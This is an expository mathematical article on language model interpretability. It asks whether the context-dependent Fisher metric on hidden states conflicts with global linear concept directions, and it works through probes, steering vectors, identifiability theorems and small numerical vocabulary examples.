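# Whether a position-dependent hidden-state metric is compatible with global linear feature directions

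## Hidden states, concept directions and distance measured by predictions

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To do this, it computes a hidden state at each layer for each position in the text. A hidden state is a list of numbers, 768 of them in the small version of GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B. Interpretability research tries to find out what hidden states encode. Much of it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, a family of claims that concepts such as gender, tense or sentiment correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. Researchers usually assume that these directions are global, meaning that the same vector represents a concept at every hidden state.

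Measuring the length of such a vector, or the similarity of two, requires a choice of geometry. One option is to measure a step between hidden states by how much it changes the model's predictions. Lengths and angles then depend on the input text, and it is no longer obvious what "the same direction" means at two different hidden states.

### From hidden state to prediction

Let λ stand for the hidden state at the input to the model's last operation, the softmax. The model also holds one vector for each token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ_y, with as many entries as λ. The inner product λ·γ_y is the token's logit. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total:

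p(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ_y) / Σ_z exp(λ·γ_z) = exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ))

Here z runs over the whole vocabulary, and A(λ), the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, makes the probabilities add up to one. If every logit rises by the same amount, A(λ) rises by that amount too and the probabilities don't change, so only differences between logits matter. A(λ) cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so the log of p(queen)/p(king) is λ·(γ_queen − γ_king), a linear function of the hidden state.

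The unembedding vectors are the same for every text. The hidden state λ varies with the context (the text before the predicted token), so each context puts λ at a different point in the same space.

This formula holds only at the softmax. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that theorems built on it do not, as they stand, apply to earlier layers. A hidden state h at an intermediate layer affects the prediction only through the layers that follow, which are nonlinear.

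### What people mean by a direction

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is older than current models. Work on word embeddings in 2013 found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so the male and female words in both pairs differ by about the same vector. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread later. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

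Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that "linear representation" covers at least three different ideas. For the concept of English versus French, "the French direction" could refer to any of them. It could be the offset, roughly the same for each pair, between the hidden states λ of contexts that differ only in language, such as "He is the" and "Il est le". It could be a probe, a vector β of coefficients such that β·λ plus a constant gives the log-odds that the next word is French. Or it could be a fixed steering vector that, when added to the hidden state, turns the output French without otherwise changing it.

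Not every concept has a linear direction. The survey's counterexamples include days of the week and months of the year, which several models arrange in a circle. The survey also describes how the choice of concept can greatly affect a linear probe's accuracy. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black versus white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" versus "your disc" reached 99%. The difficulty with metrics arises for concepts that linear probes can identify accurately.

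An offset and a steering vector are both displacements, which can be added to a hidden state. A probe is a covector, a linear function that takes a hidden state or a displacement and returns a number. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) stresses that displacements and probes behave differently when the coordinates change, which is easy to miss because a computer stores both as arrays of the same length. Suppose an engineer multiplies the third coordinate of every hidden state by ten and adjusts the next layer to compensate. The third entry of every displacement grows tenfold, and the third entry of every probe must shrink tenfold for the probe to return the same number for the same state. In general, an invertible change of coordinates M turns a displacement v into Mv and a probe β into M⁻ᵀβ (the inverse transpose of M applied to β). Converting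 between displacements and probes requires an inner product.

### Measuring a step by its effect on the output

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, but the two values agree to leading order when P and Q are close.

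Now add a small displacement δ to λ. Each token's logit changes by δ·γ_y. Putting the softmax formula into the definition of KL gives, with no approximation,

KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) = A(λ+δ) − A(λ) − δ·E[γ | λ]

where E[γ | λ] is the average unembedding vector, each token weighted by its current probability. This average is also the gradient of A at λ. The right-hand side is therefore what remains of A(λ+δ) after one takes away its value and its slope at the starting point, and for small δ the main part of the remainder is the curvature term. The matrix of second derivatives of A is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction, so

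KL(p_λ ‖ p_λ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ G(λ) δ, with G(λ) = Cov[γ | λ]

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of probing and steering on this identity. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives the same matrix from the textbook definition of Fisher information. The gradient of log p(y | λ) is γ_y minus the average unembedding vector, and the average outer product of this gradient with itself is the covariance.

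The quantity δᵀG(λ)δ is the variance of the logit change δ·γ_y over tokens y drawn from the model's current prediction. A step δ that raises the logits of all the likely tokens equally has no effect to this order, because a common shift in the logits leaves the softmax unchanged. The quantity is large when the step raises the logits of some likely tokens and lowers those of others.

This also explains why G depends on context. A given δ adds the same amount to a given token's logit in every context, but G(λ) weights tokens by their probability, which varies. It measures how much the vectors of the likely tokens differ. In an example from Park and colleagues, the likely tokens after "He is my" are words like "father" and "friend". After another of their contexts, a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", the likely tokens are verbs such as "maintain" and "operate". A displacement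 that separates "father" from "friend" but shifts the logits of all the verbs equally would be long at the first hidden state and have almost no length at the second. Two contexts with identical predictions have identical G, even if their texts differ.

A rule that assigns an inner product to small displacements at each point is a metric, and the one given by G is the Fisher metric. As Nielsen (2018), in *An elementary introduction to information geometry*, explains, a metric supplies lengths, angles and orthogonality separately at each point. For two displacements u and v at λ:

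- the squared length of u is uᵀG(λ)u;
- the cosine of the angle between them is uᵀG(λ)v divided by the product of their lengths;
- they are orthogonal when uᵀG(λ)v = 0, which means that the logit changes they cause are uncorrelated across the likely tokens.

The metric also matches each probe β to a displacement, G(λ)⁻¹β, wherever G(λ) has an inverse. The direction of this displacement varies with the hidden state. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *FishBack* that the common practice of adding β to the hidden state amounts to replacing G with the identity matrix.

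Steering mostly happens at intermediate layers. A small displacement δh of the hidden state h at such a layer changes the softmax input λ by approximately Jδh, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of λ with respect to h. The KL divergence between the predictions before and after the displacement is therefore approximately ½ δhᵀ(JᵀGJ)δh, and JᵀGJ is the pullback metric at that layer.

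Both J and G vary with context, so at an intermediate layer even the logit changes caused by a fixed displacement are no longer constant. The approximation works well for small steps. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) perturbed hidden states at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth of 11 models and compared the measured KL divergence with the predicted one. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, without a fitted scale. The models were small (125 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and the steps were deliberately kept small, so the test doesn't establish how well the formula holds for the larger steps common in steering.

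### Why this metric, and where it breaks down

An alternative is the ordinary Euclidean inner product, which treats all coordinates alike and is the same at every hidden state. But the coordinates are partly arbitrary. Park and colleagues (2023) showed that replacing every γ_y by Mγ_y + c and every λ by M⁻ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix M and any vector c, leaves all token probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends on the two sets of vectors only through those probabilities, so it has the same value for every version. Euclidean cosines between concept vectors can change from version to version, whereas the Fisher length of a displacement stays the same because the changes in λ and in the unembedding vectors cancel.

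The Fisher metric is usually called the natural choice because of Chentsov's theorem. The theorem shows that, up to a constant factor, it is the only metric on distributions over finite sets that stays the same under every sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the outcomes that loses no information about which distribution produced them. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) proves a version with somewhat different invariance conditions for the class of distributions that includes the softmax.

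The theorem is about distributions, though, and a hidden state does more than determine the next-token distribution. Zhang (2025) argues in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* that the final hidden state also carries information about later tokens, citing the success of methods that draft several tokens at once. The next-token Fisher metric assigns zero length to a change in the hidden state that affects only those later tokens. It is the natural choice for studying the next-token prediction, but the theorem does not show that it is the natural geometry of hidden states themselves.

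A metric in the strict sense gives every nonzero displacement a positive length, but in practice G(λ) often does not, at least to numerical precision. When k tokens hold nearly all the probability, their unembedding vectors differ in at most k − 1 independent directions, and G(λ) is close to zero in all the others. Park and colleagues give the example of a prediction split between "father" and "uncle". The covariance then contains the difference between those two words and almost nothing about the difference between "father" and "mother", which is needed to change gender. A big enough push would still make "mother" likely, but the second-order formula does not capture this from that starting point. In the limit where one token takes all the probability, G(λ) vanishes and every direction has length zero.

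Mathematicians call such a metric degenerate. Cosines that involve a zero-length vector are undefined, and G(λ) has no inverse to turn a probe into a displacement. The softmax paper and *FishBack* both use the standard remedy, which is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G(λ) before inverting it. This reintroduces some of the arbitrariness of Euclidean coordinates. Picozzi found that the resulting direction stays the same under a change of coordinates if the added matrix is transformed too, but shifts substantially if that matrix is reset to the identity in the new coordinates.

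### The puzzle

Let u be a fixed vector for gender and v a fixed vector for tense. Interpretability papers commonly report a single cosine for such a pair, and read a value near zero as a sign that the model keeps the two concepts apart. With the Fisher metric the cosine is

cos_λ(u, v) = uᵀG(λ)v / √( uᵀG(λ)u · vᵀG(λ)v )

and there is one of these for every context. The same two arrays of numbers can be orthogonal after one text and far from orthogonal after another. The length of u, which measures how strongly a given dose of steering will disturb the output, varies in the same way. Yao and colleagues observe that none of the usual formulations of the linear representation hypothesis needs an inner product, while much of the evidence offered for it, cosines and norms above all, does.

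How much this matters depends on how fast G changes between the contexts a model actually meets. One can also try to avoid the problem by using a single constant inner product, as Park, Choe and Veitch did with their causal inner product. Neither measuring how fast G changes nor fixing the inner product determines what "the same direction" means under the Fisher metric itself. In Nielsen's account, displacements at two different points have no built-in relation, so comparing them requires a rule for matching them. Using one global vector everywhere matches displacements that have the same entries. A concept vector then keeps its entries from context to context, but its length and its angles to other concept vectors change. A rule that preserved lengths and angles would in general have to change the entries.

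## Which claims about a direction need a metric and which do not

Checking whether two displacements have the same entries requires no metric. It only requires subtracting one hidden state from another to get a displacement, and adding that displacement to a third. A space that allows this has an affine structure, which includes straight lines, parallels and midpoints but no lengths or angles. Suppose that translating "He is the" into French moves the hidden state by the same vector as translating another English phrase. The four hidden states then form a parallelogram, however one measures distance. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a concept as linearly represented if the differences between representations that vary only in that concept are all positive multiples of one vector.

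At the input to the softmax, adding a constant vector u raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by u·(γ_queen − γ_king) after every text. The affine structure captures this constant effect. The effect on the probability distribution varies with context, and the Fisher metric captures it. If "king" and "queen" were the only possible tokens, a rise of 1 in the log-odds would take "queen" from 50% to 73% in one context and from 1% to 2.7% in another. Park and colleagues therefore judge steering by probabilities rather than by logit differences.

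A probe is also global without a metric. Its reading β·λ + b uses the same coefficients at every hidden state λ, so adding u changes the reading by β·u regardless of λ. This gives a test of independence between concepts that doesn't use angles. If β is a probe for tense, u is a steering vector for gender and β·u = 0, then steering along u never changes the probe's reading.

### Three versions of the hypothesis under a change of coordinates

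Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis has several versions, which place a concept in different mathematical spaces. They examine how each behaves under an affine change of coordinates h' = Ah + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t any fixed vector.

In the displacement version, a concept is a constant offset between hidden states, h_b − h_a ≈ v. Under a change of coordinates h → Ah + t, the shift t cancels in the subtraction and the offset becomes Av, which is still the same at every hidden state. Difference-in-means, a common way to find steering vectors, fits this version. It subtracts the average hidden state of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it, which requires no inner product.

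In the decoding version, a concept is something a linear probe can read from the hidden state. If a change of coordinates maps each hidden state h to Ah + t, the probe gives the same outputs as before once its coefficients β are replaced by β' = A⁻ᵀβ and its constant b by b − β'·t.

The superposition version treats a hidden state as a sum of many features, h = b + Σ x_i W_i, where W_i is the direction of feature i and x_i its strength. Under the change of coordinates each W_i becomes AW_i, b becomes Ab + t, and the strengths x_i stay the same. This version therefore needs no inner product either, but the usual method for finding the features does. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each hidden state from a few active features, minimise the Euclidean length of the reconstruction error, and a general matrix A changes the relative sizes of these errors. Two researchers who trained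 such networks in different coordinates could therefore find different features while testing the same hypothesis.

### Why a probe does not determine a steering vector

Many displacements raise the reading of a probe β by the same amount. If δ raises it by 1, so does δ plus any vector that β maps to zero, and in a d-dimensional space those vectors form a subspace of dimension d − 1. Choosing one displacement as *the* steering vector for β therefore requires a further rule.

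The usual rule for raising a probe's reading is to add the probe's own entries to the hidden state, but the resulting step depends on the coordinates. Suppose the probe is β = (1, 0), which reads the first coordinate of a two-dimensional state (x, y). The same states can also be described by x' = x and y' = y + x, and the probe's entries are still (1, 0) in these new coordinates. The rule gives the step (1, 0) in the old coordinates, which is (1, 1) in the new ones. Applying the rule in the new coordinates gives (1, 0) instead. Both steps raise the reading by 1, but they lead to different hidden states.

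Yao and colleagues prove that no other rule does better unless it has more to work with. A rule f that turns probes into displacements is equivariant if it gives the same displacement whichever coordinates one applies it in, which means f(A⁻ᵀβ) = Af(β) for every invertible A. In two or more dimensions, the only such rule sends every probe to zero. The proof looks at the matrices A that leave a given nonzero probe β unchanged:

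1. For each of these matrices, equivariance requires Af(β) = f(β), so the displacement f(β) must stay fixed as well.
2. Let K be the set of vectors that β ignores, and u a vector outside K. Write f(β) = αu + k, with k in K.
3. Some of the matrices keep K fixed and send u to u + m, where m can be any vector in K. They move f(β) by αm, so α must be zero.
4. Others double every vector in K. They turn k into 2k, so k must be zero too.

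In one dimension the probe ignores nothing, and dividing a constant by β works.

An inner product converts a probe into a displacement. If the inner product is fixed in advance, such as the Euclidean one, the resulting displacement is the same in all coordinate systems that differ by a rotation, reflection or shift. But doubling every coordinate doubles the entries of a displacement and halves those of a probe, so the two still point the same way but their relative length changes by a factor of four. The Fisher metric G avoids this restriction because it transforms along with the coordinates. Under any invertible linear change of coordinates A, G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, so for a probe β, G⁻¹β becomes AG⁻¹β, which is how displacements transform. However, G depends on the context, so the displacement does too.

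Park and colleagues make the same objection to adding a probe to a hidden state, which they call a "type mismatch". They start from what steering is meant to achieve. Suppose one wants the probe to read a chosen value c after steering, while the hidden state moves as little as possible. If "as little as possible" refers to Euclidean distance, the solution is λ₀ + sβ for some number s, the usual practice. If it refers to the KL divergence from the original prediction, the solution is different. The gradient of KL(p_λ₀ ‖ p_λ) with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), where φ(λ) = E[γ | λ], the average unembedding vector under the prediction, is called the dual coordinates. At the minimum this gradient must be a multiple of β, so

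φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + sβ

Here the types match, because φ changes under a change of coordinates in the same way as a probe (apart from a constant shift). This formula is the basis of the method that Park and colleagues call dual steering. For a small step δ that should raise the reading by ε, it reduces to

δ = ε G(λ)⁻¹β / (βᵀG(λ)⁻¹β)

provided G(λ) has an inverse. A changing metric affects the direction of this step only if it changes the direction of G(λ)⁻¹β. If G merely grew or shrank by an overall factor from one context to the next, the least disturbing step for a given ε would be the same vector everywhere.

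The type argument does not count against all steering with fixed vectors. A difference of mean hidden states is a displacement, so one can add it to a hidden state without converting it. Park and colleagues use such a difference, between the mean hidden states of two sets of texts, as one of the two "probes" in their experiments. Using a displacement as a probe is the reverse conversion, and it also requires an inner product. They report that it works in practice, which is evidence about the models and concepts they tested but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

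### How a metric enters through the evidence

If none of the versions needs an inner product, a changing metric cannot refute them directly and can only undermine some of the evidence for them. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any affine change preserves the rank of a set of hidden states and the subspace they span. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, nearest neighbours and the leading principal components (the directions in which the data vary most). Norms and the size of an intervention change even under uniform rescaling.

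A single study often mixes claims that need a metric with claims that do not. Yao and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others on refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Arditi and others computed one difference-in-means vector and added it to hidden states, an intervention that depends on the vector's length. They also removed each hidden state's component along the vector, which uses only the vector's direction but takes an inner product to find the component. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and others reported them together as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but say they support claims about different mathematical objects.

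They also give a case where a computation depends on arbitrary coordinates. In an attention layer, each position has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the inner product q·k determines how strongly one position attends to another. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves these products, and so the network's function, unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two keys. (The rotary position encoding common in current models restricts Λ but still allows unequal rescaling of different coordinates.) KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, could therefore discard different tokens in two networks that behave identically. Yao and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two keys by the average squared change in q·k when one replaces the other. This distance, like the Fisher metric, measures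 a step by its effect on later computation, but it is constant because it averages over queries.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of parameters, so the angles in that network are facts about it. Yao and colleagues agree, but they want evidence that the angles recur across random seeds and training runs before anyone treats them as more than that. Jiang and colleagues offer a reason the angles might recur. In a simplified model of language, they find that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in the Euclidean sense, even though the training objective does not single out that inner product. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2. If this holds generally, Euclidean cosines carry information about how a model learned its concepts, but they would still not measure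 how much steering one concept disturbs the predictions associated with another.

### Does the changing metric rule out a flat geometry?

Park and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that "a flat geometry cannot suffice" to capture the semantic structure of the space. This claim appears to conflict with the view that concepts can be constant vectors. They support it by comparing two ways of going halfway between a context where the model predicts "Paris" and one where it predicts "Berlin".

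The first way is to average the hidden states. The probability of each token is then proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities, which favours tokens that both contexts allow. In the experiment "Paris" and "Berlin" lost probability, and words such as "the" and "called" gained. The alternative is to average the dual coordinates φ, which gave roughly an even mixture of the two predictions. (The mixture is exact only if some hidden state produces it. Otherwise the result is the softmax distribution with the same average unembedding vector as the mixture.)

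G(λ) is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to λ. If G were constant, φ would be a linear function of λ plus a constant, and the two midpoints would coincide. They differ, so G cannot be constant, and no single inner product is exactly right everywhere. Straight lines in λ can still be meaningful, since both midpoints in the experiment have a sensible interpretation and each lies on a straight line in its own coordinates. Park and colleagues call the geometry "dually flat" for this reason, and they note that neither line is a shortest path under the Fisher metric. A geometry in which the same lines are straight in both λ and φ, as in Euclidean space, is not sufficient.

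This reading of the claim is compatible with Yao and colleagues' argument. They hold that one can state the hypothesis without an inner product, while Park and colleagues hold that one constant inner product does not handle interpolation and steering correctly. Park and colleagues' main theorem even relies on a global direction, since it assumes a probe β·λ + b with the same β at every hidden state. The papers would conflict only if Yao and colleagues claimed that the affine structure of λ captures everything about meaning, which they do not.

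Whether a concept is linear can still depend on the coordinates. An offset that is constant in λ is generally not constant in φ, although both coordinate systems describe the same predictions. Anyone who calls a concept linear therefore has to say in which coordinates, and should have a reason for choosing them.

### What the model's predictions can settle

For λ, part of the reason comes from identifiability theorems, which establish how far a model's predictions determine its hidden states. Certain linear changes to λ and the unembedding vectors leave all predictions the same. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) builds on earlier work in statistics to prove the converse. If two models of the softmax form with hidden states of the same size make identical predictions, an invertible linear map relates their hidden states.

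The proof is short. Identical predictions imply identical log-odds for every pair of tokens. Writing λ̃ and γ̃ for the second model, this means that for every text

(γ̃_a − γ̃_b)·λ̃ = (γ_a − γ_b)·λ

Suppose we choose d pairs of tokens, where d is the number of entries in λ, and use their difference vectors in the two models as the columns of L̃ and L. The d equations then combine into L̃ᵀλ̃ = Lᵀλ. If both matrices are invertible, λ̃ = L̃⁻ᵀLᵀλ, so the same matrix maps λ to λ̃ for every text.

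The requirement that such pairs exist is the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) requires that one model's hidden states span the whole d-dimensional space and that the differences between its unembedding vectors do too. For the differences to span the space, the model needs at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and hidden states with on the order of a thousand entries, so Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider the condition easy to satisfy.

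A linear map takes a constant offset to a constant offset and a global probe to a global probe, so under these conditions a concept is linear in λ either in all models with the same predictions or in none. But a linear map can change the angle between two vectors. If two concept vectors are not multiples of each other, their Euclidean cosine could take any value strictly between −1 and 1 without any change in the model's predictions.

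Marconato and colleagues also show that, when diversity holds, the difference between the unembedding vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" if and only if the log-odds of the first pair are the same multiple of the log-odds of the second after every text. One could check this from the output probabilities alone.

When diversity fails, however, the theorem guarantees a linear correspondence only between the parts of the hidden states and unembedding vectors that contribute to the logits. The rest can differ in arbitrary, nonlinear ways, so vectors that are parallel in one model may be parallel in another only within the subspace that affects the logits. Marconato and colleagues note that large distortions of this kind would hide parallel offsets, yet researchers often see such offsets when they plot the leading principal components. They suggest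 that either diversity holds in practice or something about training keeps the distortions small.

Trained models also never make exactly identical predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee that a linear map relates two models' hidden states. In their construction, every unembedding vector has length ρ. A second model swaps these vectors among the tokens and moves the hidden states that share a most likely token along with that token's vector. As ρ grows, both models give nearly all the probability to the same token in each context, and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The hidden states of each model don't change as ρ grows, however, and no linear map relates the two sets. The Fisher metric also goes to zero in this limit, so the predictions become insensitive to the hidden state's exact position.

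The experimental evidence is mixed. Roeder and colleagues found that trained networks came closer to being linear transformations of each other with more data, more capacity and longer training. Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences between some image classifiers that performed similarly well, although wider networks were more alike on synthetic data. These results limit the inference that similar models must share the same linear concepts, but they don't affect whether a vector is constant within one model.

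### What a nonlinear change of coordinates would do

A nonlinear change of coordinates ψ approximately multiplies a small displacement v at hidden state h by the matrix of derivatives of ψ at h. This matrix varies with h, so a constant vector becomes one that varies, and a linear probe becomes a nonlinear function. The map from λ to φ is such a change, with G(λ) as its matrix of derivatives, so a fixed small step δ in λ becomes approximately G(λ)δ in φ, which depends on the context.

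The Fisher length of a small step, by contrast, stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates, because the metric transforms with the step. A claim that a direction is constant therefore depends on a different structure from claims about lengths and angles. A nonlinear change of coordinates destroys that structure, and adding a metric does not restore it.

At the softmax, log-odds are linear in λ, which is a reason to prefer λ to φ for questions about log-odds. Intermediate layers offer no such reason. Picozzi notes that any invertible linear change to the hidden states of such a layer leaves the predictions unchanged if the following layers compensate, and the same is true of a nonlinear change that the next step undoes. Predictions alone therefore cannot determine which displacements at two intermediate hidden states count as equal. The architecture provides some guidance, because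 each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state, which makes vector addition in the usual coordinates part of the computation. This argument is weaker than the theorem available at the softmax.

The table sorts common claims by the structure they need. The last column shows whether a changing metric threatens each claim, meaning that the claim can be true in one context and false in another because G differs between them.

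| Claim | Structure it needs | Does a changing metric threaten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a concept in the text moves the hidden state by the same vector in every context | Addition and subtraction of hidden states | No |
| One probe reads the concept at every hidden state | A function β·λ + b, linear up to a constant | No |
| Steering one concept leaves the probe for another unchanged | The number β·u for a probe and a displacement | No |
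| A steering vector changes the log-odds of two tokens by the same amount in every context | Addition of hidden states and the softmax formula | No at the softmax; at earlier layers the change can vary because the Jacobian varies |
| 3u is three times as large a step as u | Multiplication of displacements by numbers | No, though the KL divergence it causes need not grow in a fixed proportion |
| Two concept vectors are orthogonal | An inner product, up to scale | Yes, if orthogonality refers to the Fisher metric |
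| One steering vector disturbs the predictions more than another | A metric based on predictions | Yes, the order can reverse between contexts |
| A probe has one corresponding steering vector | An inner product | Yes, unless G(λ)⁻¹β stays the same |
| One vector changes the concept with the least disturbance in every context | A metric based on predictions | Yes, unless G(λ)⁻¹β keeps its direction |

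## Two small vocabularies worked through with numbers

Whether G(λ)⁻¹β keeps the same direction as λ changes depends on the unembedding vectors. For a gender probe, the direction stays constant with a vocabulary of four suitably placed words but varies when one of those words is removed. Both examples use a hidden state with only two entries, λ = (a, b), so readers can check every number with a calculator.

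### Man, woman, king and queen

Suppose the vocabulary consists of these four words:

| Word | Unembedding vector | Logit | Probability at (0, 0) | Probability at (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.060 |
| woman | (1, 0) | a | 0.25 | 0.440 |
| king | (0, 1) | b | 0.25 | 0.060 |
| queen | (1, 1) | a + b | 0.25 | 0.440 |

The first entry of each vector marks female words and the second marks royal ones. The exponentials of the logits add up to

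1 + e^a + e^b + e^(a+b) = (1 + e^a)(1 + e^b)

Because this total is a product, each word's probability is also a product. The next word is female with probability σ(a) and, independently, royal with probability σ(b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. "Queen" therefore has probability σ(a)σ(b).

Independence makes the covariance between the two entries of the unembedding vectors zero, so the Fisher metric contains only their variances:

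G(λ) = diag( σ(a)(1 − σ(a)), σ(b)(1 − σ(b)) )

The metric is diag(0.25, 0.25) at (0, 0) and diag(0.105, 0.25) at (2, 0). Only the first entry shrinks, so the metric changes in shape as well as size. The gender axis (1, 0) and the royalty axis (0, 1) are still orthogonal at every hidden state, so a changing metric can coexist with global orthogonal directions.

The lengths do vary. The Fisher length of (1, 0) is 0.5 at the first hidden state and 0.32 at the second. Adding (1, 0) causes a KL divergence of 0.120 nats from (0, 0) and 0.041 nats from (2, 0). (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

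For the gender probe β = (1, 0), the second entry of G(λ)⁻¹β is zero at every λ, so the least disturbing way to raise the probe's reading is always a step along (1, 0). This holds even though G changes with λ by more than an overall scale factor.

The reason is that A(λ), the logarithm of the total above, is a function of a alone plus a function of b alone. Nielsen (2019), in *On geodesic triangles with right angles in a dually flat space*, calls such functions separable and notes that they make the coordinate axes orthogonal everywhere, though the axes' lengths generally vary. Other pairs of directions can be orthogonal at one hidden state but not at another. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal at (0, 0), but their cosine is −0.41 at (2, 0). For the probe (1, 1), which measures gender and royalty together, the least disturbing direction is (1, 1) at the first of these hidden states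 and (1, 0.42) at the second.

### The same vocabulary without "queen"

If we delete "queen" and leave the other three vectors as they are, the exponentials add up to 1 + e^a + e^b, which is no longer a product. If p_w and p_k are the probabilities of "woman" and "king", the diagonal entries of G(λ) are p_w(1 − p_w) and p_k(1 − p_k). Both off-diagonal entries are −p_w·p_k, which is negative because no word is now both female and royal. Nielsen derives this matrix for any number of outcomes and gives the family as an example of a non-separable function.

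Putting the matrix into the formula for the cosine between the gender and royalty axes gives, after some cancelling,

cos = −√( σ(a)σ(b) )

The product under the root equals the probability of "queen" at the same hidden state in the four-word vocabulary, so the two axes are nearly orthogonal only where "queen" would have been unlikely.

To find the least disturbing step for the probe β = (1, 0), look for a displacement (δ₁, δ₂) that G(λ) maps to a multiple of (1, 0). The second entry of the result must be zero:

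−p_w·p_k·δ₁ + p_k(1 − p_k)·δ₂ = 0

so δ₂/δ₁ = p_w/(1 − p_k) = e^a/(1 + e^a) = σ(a), and the step is proportional to (1, σ(a)). Raising a on its own gives "woman" more weight, which takes probability from both "man" and "king". Raising b by σ(a) times as much gives "king" back exactly what it would have lost.

| Hidden state (a, b) | Cosine between the axes | Least disturbing direction | Its ordinary angle to the gender axis | KL divergence it saves, for a small step |
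|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.50 | (1, 0.50) | 27° | 25% |
| (2, 0) | −0.66 | (1, 0.88) | 41° | 44% |
| (−4, −4) | −0.02 | (1, 0.02) | 1° | 0.03% |
| (0, −4) | −0.09 | (1, 0.50) | 27° | 0.9% |

The last column compares the step with one along (1, 0) that raises the probe's reading by the same small amount. The step's squared length in the Fisher metric is smaller by a fraction σ(a)σ(b), the square of the cosine. The ordinary angle between the two steps is a poor guide to how much the direction matters. It is 27° at both (0, 0) and (0, −4), but at (0, −4) "king" has a probability of only 0.009, so it hardly matters whether the step keeps that probability fixed. The angle measured with the Fisher metric is 30° at (0, 0) and 5° at (0, −4).

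The usual remedy for a nearly degenerate metric, adding αI to G before inverting it, has its largest effect in the same places. Park and colleagues set α to 0.005 in their experiments on the language model Gemma-3-4B. With that value the direction at (0, 0) barely moves, from (1, 0.50) to (1, 0.49), while at (0, −4) it moves from (1, 0.50) to (1, 0.32), closer to the fixed vector. (The numbers are only illustrative, because the effect of α depends on the scale of the unembedding vectors.)

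### Moving gender from a = 0 to a = 2

Suppose we want to raise the probe's reading from 0 to 2, starting at (0, 0). We can add the fixed vector (2, 0), or we can recompute the least disturbing direction at each point and follow it. The second path has slope σ(a), so b rises to the integral of σ from 0 to 2, which is log((1 + e²)/2) ≈ 1.43.

| Hidden state | man | woman | king | KL divergence from the start |
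|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| After the fixed vector (2, 0) | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.474 nats |
| End of the curved path (2, 1.43) | 0.079 | 0.587 | 0.333 | 0.289 nats |

At both endpoints, "woman" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "man". The fixed vector also lowers the probability of "king" by two thirds, while the curved path leaves it unchanged.

A generalisation of Pythagoras' theorem shows that no other endpoint with a = 2 gives a smaller KL divergence. Nielsen states that if a segment straight in λ meets a segment straight in the dual coordinates φ at a right angle under the Fisher metric, the KL divergences along the two segments add up to the divergence between the outer points. Here φ = (p_w, p_k), and the curved path changes only p_w, so it is straight in φ. The segment from (2, 1.43) to (2, 0) changes only b, so it is straight in λ. The two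 meet at a right angle, so their divergences add up to 0.289 + 0.185 = 0.474. Going from (2, 1.43) to any other point with a = 2 also adds a positive amount to 0.289.

Adding (2, 1.43) in a single step reaches the same endpoint as the curved path, so a fixed displacement is just as good for this starting point and dose. That displacement is wrong from other starting points, since the best total displacement for raising the reading by 2 is (2, 0.11) from a = −4 and (2, 1.89) from a = 2.

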